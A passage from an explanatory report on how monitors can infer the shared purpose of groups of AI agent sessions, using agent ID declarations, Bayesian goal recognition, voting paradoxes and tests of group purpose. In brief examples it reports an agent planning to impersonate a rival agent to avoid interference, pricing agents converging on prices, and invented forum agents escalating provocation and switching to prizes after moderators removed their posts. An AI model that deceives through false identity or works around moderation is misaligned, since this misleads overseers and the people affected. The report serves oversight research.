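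That is a large improvement, but it depends on which groups remain undeclared. The innocent ones may be unusual in other ways, such as running their own models or valuing anonymity. If that led the detector to wrongly flag 3% of them, it would raise about 30 false alarms, and fewer than a quarter of all its alarms would be real.

It also depends on hostile groups being unable to get a declaration. If half of the ten hostile groups got one, and the monitor ignored every group that had one, the monitor would catch only four or five of them. Chan, Wei and colleagues give the example of TrustARC, a company that certified websites' privacy policies, often without checking them. One study found that certified sites were significantly less trustworthy than uncertified ones. The operators in the GTG-1002 campaign also declared a false purpose. A declaration should therefore lower suspicion only as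 far as somebody has checked it.

An honest operator's agents can make false declarations too. Anthropic gave three agents conflicting instructions to convert the same program into different programming languages. One agent planned to make its version identify itself as a rival agent's so that the rival's software would leave it alone. This is a good reason for the operator's software, rather than the agent, to sign records, as in *Attesting Outputs and Delegation Ancestry in Multi-Agent AI Systems*.

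Services that refused agents without IDs would shut out people who run their own models and have no provider to issue IDs. IDs can also let companies follow a user from site to site, as cookies do. Chan and colleagues (2024) recommend limited trials of IDs where agents can do the most damage, such as when they make large payments or contact people. They want agents without IDs to keep their access to services, although a service that handles payments could limit how often these agents make requests. They also suggest a tool that would issue IDs to people who run their own agents, much as Let's Encrypt automated certificates for websites.

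## Why the purposes of the members do not settle the purpose of the group

Even when an operator's records show which sessions share a task, an observer may not know what the task was for. Finding out what each session was trying to do and combining the answers often fails to reveal that purpose, even when nobody is lying.

### The same parts fit several wholes

Suppose three sessions work on one company's systems. One maps the network, a second checks which logins work, and a third summarises a customer database. A thief might want all of this done, but so might a security auditor hired by the company.

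Working back from actions to the goal behind them is called *plan recognition* or *goal recognition*. In *Heuristics for Planning, Plan Recognition and Parsing* (2016), Miquel Ramírez and Hector Geffner describe it as the reverse of planning, which starts with a goal and looks for actions that achieve it. Their first method, from 2009, kept every goal for which some optimal plan fitted the observed actions. It ruled out the true goal as soon as someone made a detour, and it didn't rank the goals that remained.

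Their 2010 method gives each goal a probability. As *Temporally Extended Goal Recognition in Fully Observable Non-Deterministic Domain Models* (2023) explains, it computes two plans for every goal, one that complies with the observed actions and one that doesn't. If $\Delta$ is the cost of the complying plan minus the cost of the other, the probability of the observations $O$ given the goal $G$ is

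$$P(O \mid G) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{\beta\Delta}},$$

where $\beta$ sets how strongly the method expects people to choose the cheaper plan. Suppose a driver turns east at a junction. If the driver is going home, the eastern route takes 10 minutes and the best alternative takes 12, so $\Delta = -2$. With $\beta = 1$, the turn has a probability of 0.88. If the driver is going to the office, the eastern route takes 14 minutes and the alternative 12, and the probability is only 0.12.

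Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2009), in *Action understanding as inverse planning*, proposed a very similar idea to explain how people understand each other. An observer has a rough model of how a sensible person would pursue each possible goal, and runs the model backwards. Both approaches use Bayes' rule:

$$P(G \mid \text{tasks}) \propto P(G)\,P(\text{tasks} \mid G).$$

$P(G)$ is the *prior*, the probability of the goal before the observer has seen any tasks. The probabilities on the right are then scaled to add up to 1 over all the goals. Here are some invented numbers for the three sessions.

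| Evidence | Probability if theft | Probability if authorised audit | Resulting probability of theft |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (the priors) | 0.02 | 0.98 | 2% |
| Mapping the network | 0.5 | 0.3 | 3% |
| Checking logins | 0.5 | 0.3 | 3% |
| Summarising a database | 0.6 | 0.1 | 11% |
| All three tasks | 0.15 | 0.009 | 25% |

An analyst who judged each transcript separately would never put theft above 11%. To judge the three together, the analyst multiplies the likelihoods, which gives $0.5 \times 0.5 \times 0.6 = 0.15$ for theft and $0.3 \times 0.3 \times 0.1 = 0.009$ for an audit. Multiplying by the priors gives 0.003 and 0.00882, so the probability of theft is $0.003/0.01182$, or about 25%, and an audit is still about three times as likely.

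### What the 25% takes for granted

The calculation assumes that the sessions are linked. If they belong to three unrelated customers, there is no single goal, and the analyst can't multiply the likelihoods in this way. The tasks are only weak evidence of a link, because the combination has a probability of 0.0118 if the sessions share a goal and 0.0102 if each has its own, a likelihood ratio of 1.16. The analyst needs other evidence, such as shared files or a delegation record.

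The calculation also assumes that the tasks are independent once the goal is known. Suppose auditors work from a checklist, and anyone who summarises a database for an audit has always mapped the network and checked the logins first. The analyst would then be wrong to count the three tasks as separate pieces of evidence. All three would appear in 10% of audits instead of 0.9%, and the probability of theft would fall from 25% to 3%.

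The prior matters just as much. If 10% of such groups were thieves instead of 2%, the same tasks would make theft 65% likely.

An incomplete list of goals is harder to notice, because Bayes' rule divides all the probability among the goals the analyst has thought of. For example, the company might also be moving to new computer systems. If this goal has a prior of 0.10, taken from the audit's share, and likelihoods of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.8 for the three tasks, it becomes the most probable explanation at 77%, and theft drops to 6%.

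Inverse planning also requires a model of what the agents believe, because agents acting on a false belief, like those that attacked Hugging Face, can seem to have a goal they don't have.

### Working out the teams and the goals together

In practice, an observer usually has to work out the groups and their goals at the same time. Thomas, Ramos and Meneguzzi (2026) tested this in *Multi-Agent Goal Recognition with Team- and Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning*, using Blocksworld, a standard planning puzzle about stacking blocks. Four agents worked in two pairs. Each pair had its own seven blocks and a hidden goal of building a tower of two to four blocks in a particular order. There were 1,092 possible towers per pair and six ways to assign the agents to pairs, so the observer had to choose among $6 \times 1{,}092^2 = 7{,}154{,}784$ hypotheses.

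The researchers trained a neural network to estimate how likely an agent on a given team with a given goal would be to take each action. They scored each hypothesis about the teams and their goals by adding up the logarithms of these probabilities for all the agents' actions. Because each team's score didn't depend on the other team's goal, the program could search for each team's best goal separately. It could also reject a division of the agents into teams if even the best goals for those teams scored too low. At the last step, it built only 10 complete hypotheses, which were the same top ten found by a search through all 7.15 million.

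The program ended with the right answer in all 20 runs. On average, it identified the teams after 1.6 steps, but needed 6.4 to 7.2 steps to identify what they were building. The runs averaged only 7.0 to 8.4 steps, so the agents had often nearly finished by then.

Both results probably overstate how well the method works. The teams were easy to recognise because each had its own blocks, so agents that handled the same blocks had to be teammates. The program also penalised any goal that the agents hadn't achieved by the end of a run, so some of its success may have come from seeing the finished towers. It saw every action, which few observers of real agents can do. The number of possible groupings also grows very quickly with the number of agents. Ten sessions can be divided into groups in 115,975 ways, and an observer would still have to work out each group's goal.

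The shortcut of scoring teams separately fails when one agent's goal depends on another's. *Help or Hinder* (Ullman, Baker and colleagues, 2009) extended inverse planning to such cases. An observer decides whether one agent is helping or hindering another's attempt to climb a hill or open a box. A helper's actions may make no sense until the observer knows what the other agent wants, as with the agent that agreed to risk crashing its own system so that others could learn from the result.

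A monitor could instead ask a language model to infer the goal. *Zero-Shot Goal Recognition with Large Language Models* (Gusmão, Oren and colleagues, 2026) tested this on four planning puzzles with one observed agent and an average of about 14 possible goals. It compared the models with a simple method based on *landmarks*, which are actions that every plan for a goal must include. This method chooses the goal with the largest share of its landmarks already observed. Both the models and the landmark method could name several goals if they tied for first, and an answer counted as correct if it included the true goal.

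| Recogniser | Correct with 10% of actions seen | With 50% | With 100% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Landmark method | 45% | 69% | 99% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 67% | 77% | 97% |
| GPT-5.4 | 47% | 45% | 79% |
| GPT-4o | 44% | 36% | 45% |
| Qwen 3.5-9B | 3% | 7% | 25% |

GPT-OSS-20B did well with little evidence partly because it named about five goals at a time, compared with 1.3 for the landmark method. GPT-4o did no better with all the evidence than with a tenth of it. Gusmão and colleagues conclude that it relied on prior knowledge of such puzzles and failed to incorporate new evidence. Newer models may do better, but anyone who uses a language model as a monitor's judge should check that its answers improve as evidence accumulates. If they don't, collecting evidence from more sessions won't help the monitor.

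Landmarks also help an observer decide what to look for. None of the three tasks at the company is a landmark of theft, because a thief could skip any of them. But a thief has to get the database out, and an auditor has to report to the company. Seeing either event would distinguish theft from an audit far better than seeing another network scan.

### A group can decide what its members reject

So far, the group has had one goal that the observer didn't know. But the way a group combines its members' views can also produce a decision that most of them oppose. The philosopher Philip Pettit gives a legal example in *Groups with Minds of Their Own* (2003). Three judges must decide whether a defendant is liable for an injury. By law, the defendant is liable only if their negligence caused the harm and they had a duty of care.

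| Judge | Did negligence cause the harm? | Was there a duty of care? | Is the defendant liable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Yes | No | No |
| B | No | Yes | No |
| C | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

The majority's views are inconsistent even though each judge's views are consistent. If the court votes on liability, the defendant goes free. If it votes on the two premises and applies the law to the results, the defendant is liable, although two of the three judges would find no liability. Pettit calls this the *discursive dilemma*. The pattern isn't very rare. If each judge decided each premise by tossing a coin, it would appear in 6 of the 64 possible outcomes.

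With two premises, at least one member must agree with the group's conclusion, because any two majorities have a member in common. But with three premises, every member can disagree with it. In Pettit's example, three workers who own a company consider giving up a pay rise to buy safety equipment. They agree to do so only if the danger is serious, the equipment works and the loss is bearable. Each worker rejects a different one of these premises, so all three oppose giving up the pay rise. But each premise has a two-to-one majority, so a chair who takes votes on the premises and derives the decision from the results will announce that the group has chosen to give it up.

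The same thing could happen with AI agents. Suppose a program asks three reviewing agents whether a software update is needed, safe and properly tested, and releases the update if each question gets a majority of yes votes. The program could release the update even if all three agents thought the company shouldn't, so an investigator couldn't infer the program's decision from the agents' opinions of the release alone.

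### Does the group have a mind of its own?

Christian List, another philosopher, and Pettit proved that better voting rules can't remove the problem entirely. Moen (2021), in *Eliminating Group Agency*, sets out the four conditions in their proof. When the questions are logically connected, no rule can do all of the following:

- accept any consistent set of views from each member
- always produce a complete and consistent set of group views
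- give every member equal weight
- settle each question using only the members' views on that question, with the same rule for every question

List and Pettit would give up the last condition. A group could then derive its conclusion from its votes on the premises. Requiring a larger majority would also prevent inconsistency, but with three questions the majority has to exceed two thirds, and the group would often fail to reach a decision.

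Pettit argues that any group with a lasting purpose will come under pressure to keep its views consistent. A political party might vote in March not to raise taxes and in June to spend more on defence. In September, a majority of members might also want to spend more on everything else, even though each member's own views are consistent. The party can't pursue all three policies and still be credible, so it will usually have to let earlier decisions limit later ones.

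List and Pettit argue that a group that does this is an agent in its own right because it functions as one, not because some mysterious substance exists besides its members. It forms judgements, acts on them and revises them for reasons, and its judgements can differ from those of all its members. On their view, an observer who looks only at individuals will miss patterns in the group's behaviour. Two groups whose members have identical views can reach opposite decisions if their procedures differ.

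Individualists reply that the members still explain everything. Anthony Quinton held that a group's beliefs are simply those of all or most of its members, but this doesn't fit the workers' decision. Moen makes the better argument that members don't have to vote sincerely. In Moen's example, a committee will give an academic tenure if a majority considers the candidate a good researcher and a majority considers the candidate a good teacher. One member likes the research but not the teaching, and so opposes tenure. If this member cares most about the result, they will do better to vote against the research too. The candidate then fails when the committee votes on research and teaching separately, just as in a direct vote on tenure. In these examples, what the members care about decides the outcome, whichever procedure they use.

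The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Shared Agency* gives another individualist reply. If each member intends to keep the group consistent, those intentions may explain its consistency without a group mind.

Moen's argument is weaker when applied to an orchestrated swarm because it assumes that voters know how the others will vote. A subagent may see only its own question and not know what decision its answer will feed into. An individualist can still point to whoever wrote the rule that combines the answers. But if the agents worked out the rule between themselves, there may be no such person, and List and Pettit's account becomes more attractive.

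An observer doesn't need to settle this debate. Whichever side is right, knowing the members' sincere views isn't enough. The observer also needs to know how the group combines those views and whether the members voted strategically.

### An effect without a purpose

A pattern can also look purposeful when there is no group behind it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses John Searle's example of people scattered about a park who all run to a central shelter when it starts to rain. Dancers could make exactly the same movements as part of a performance, so an observer couldn't tell the two scenes apart from the movements alone. Only the dancers are acting together, and Searle's explanation is that only they intend to act as a "we".

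Many polluters pursuing their own projects can together cause severe environmental damage that none of them intends or could cause alone. The damage is not their purpose, even if they produce it reliably. Anthropic's pricing agents, which matched prices without a private channel, may likewise have produced an effect that they never agreed on.

Conversely, a member can contribute to a group's purpose without sharing it. In another of the encyclopedia's examples, the United States funds physics research to win the space race, and a graduate student with no interest in the race takes the money to build a career. A subagent is in a similar position when it tidies a list of names for a dossier it hasn't seen.

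### Four tests of a group's purpose

Someone who asks what a group is for could be asking what the orchestrator intended, what the members jointly accept, what best predicts the group's next acts, or what the group keeps pursuing when something gets in its way.

An observer can establish an orchestrator's intention most easily from its instructions, if they are available. But a group may have no orchestrator, and if it has one, the agents may do something the orchestrator didn't intend.

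Joint acceptance requires more than similar wishes. According to the philosopher Michael Bratman, people share an intention when each intends that they act together, each intends their detailed plans to fit together, and all of them know this about each other. Margaret Gilbert, another philosopher, adds that each must openly express readiness to commit, and that nobody can then withdraw without the others' agreement. Neither account obviously requires people to have the same reasons. Politicians from rival parties, for example, can pass a law together for incompatible reasons. Agents that see only their own parts of a task would not meet these conditions, even if the orchestrator had a clear plan.

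The test of prediction comes from Daniel Dennett's *intentional stance*. As Moen explains it, an observer treats a system as a rational agent, works out what it ought to believe and want, and predicts its behaviour from that. The system counts as an agent if this is the best way to interpret it. For a group, the observer should compare these predictions with ones based on the members separately. The observer can also compare rival purposes by how probable the group's next acts were under each. If three successive acts each have a probability of 0.6 under one purpose and 0.2 under another, the evidence favours the first by $3^3$, or 27 to 1. The observer has to write down the predictions in advance, since almost any purpose can be made to fit acts that have already happened.

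A harder test is to see what happens when one member of the group is blocked. In *Bayesian models of human action understanding* (2005), Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum used an inferred goal to predict what an agent would do when the constraints around it changed. Suppose 100 visitors to a public website are each requesting different records, and the site blocks one of them. If somebody wants the complete set, another visitor should soon request the missing records. If the visitors are unrelated, those records will probably go unrequested. The polluters wouldn't pass this test either, because when one factory closes, the others don't produce more smoke to make up for it.

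Persistence doesn't prove a joint purpose, though, because agents may each react to an obstacle separately, as with the deleted pages on the German-language wiki. A group can also give up because its budget has run out, even if it still has the same goal.

An invented case shows how much answers about a group's purpose can differ. A council hires a contractor to find out what residents think of a housing plan. The contractor's software runs 40 openly labelled agents that post questions on local forums, and gives more work to agents whose posts get more replies. On a shared board, the agents agree to involve as many residents as possible. Posts that annoy people get the most replies, so the agents' questions become steadily more provocative. When moderators start removing these posts, the agents switch to offering prizes for answers.

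| Test | Main evidence | Apparent purpose |
|---|---|---|
| What the orchestrator intended | The contractor's instructions to the software | Measure residents' opinions |
| What the members jointly accept | Messages on the shared board | Involve as many residents as possible |
| What best predicts the next acts | Posts before the moderators stepped in | Start arguments about housing |
| What the group pursues when obstructed | The switch to prizes | Get replies |

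Until the moderators acted, the aims "start arguments" and "get replies" predicted nearly the same posts. The removals made it possible to tell them apart, because a group trying to start arguments would have looked for another way to do so. Getting replies is therefore the best explanation of what the group did, even though the contractor wanted a survey and no agent described its aim that way. The group's aim came from the rule that decided which agents got more work.

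Each of the four answers is useful. A moderator who needs to predict what the agents will try next should consider that they seek replies. A court deciding whether the contractor misled the council needs to know what the contractor intended.

### How to state a finding

A careful finding should list the rival explanations, give each a probability and identify the evidence that would distinguish between them. One of the explanations should be that the sessions have no common purpose.

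Suppose that, before considering the tasks of the three sessions at the company, the analyst finds some shared notes that make it 80% likely the sessions are linked. The second column below shows the probabilities the analyst can then calculate from the earlier figures, including those for a move to new systems. The other columns show how these probabilities would change once the analyst learned whether someone had copied the data to storage outside the company's control. The calculations assume that such copying happens in 80% of thefts, 2% of audits and moves, and 7% of cases with three unrelated jobs, since one of those jobs could itself be part of a theft.

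| Explanation | Probability now | If someone copied the data out | If nobody did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Theft | 6% | 66% | 1% |
| Authorised audit | 15% | 4% | 16% |
| Move to new systems | 69% | 20% | 73% |
| Three unrelated jobs | 10% | 10% | 10% |

Checking for a copy would help a lot to distinguish theft from the innocent explanations, but it would not show whether the sessions are linked. The analyst would need a record of who started the sessions to establish that. Asking the company whether it had ordered an audit would help to distinguish the audit from the move. In the July 2026 attack, some of the best evidence for telling the rival motives apart was that the agents already had the flags.

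The analyst should publish the priors and likelihoods as well as the result, so that someone who thinks theft is more common can redo the calculation. The analyst should also state which test of purpose they used. In the housing case, one investigator could report that the operation was a survey and another that it was a system for getting replies, and both could be right if they used different tests.
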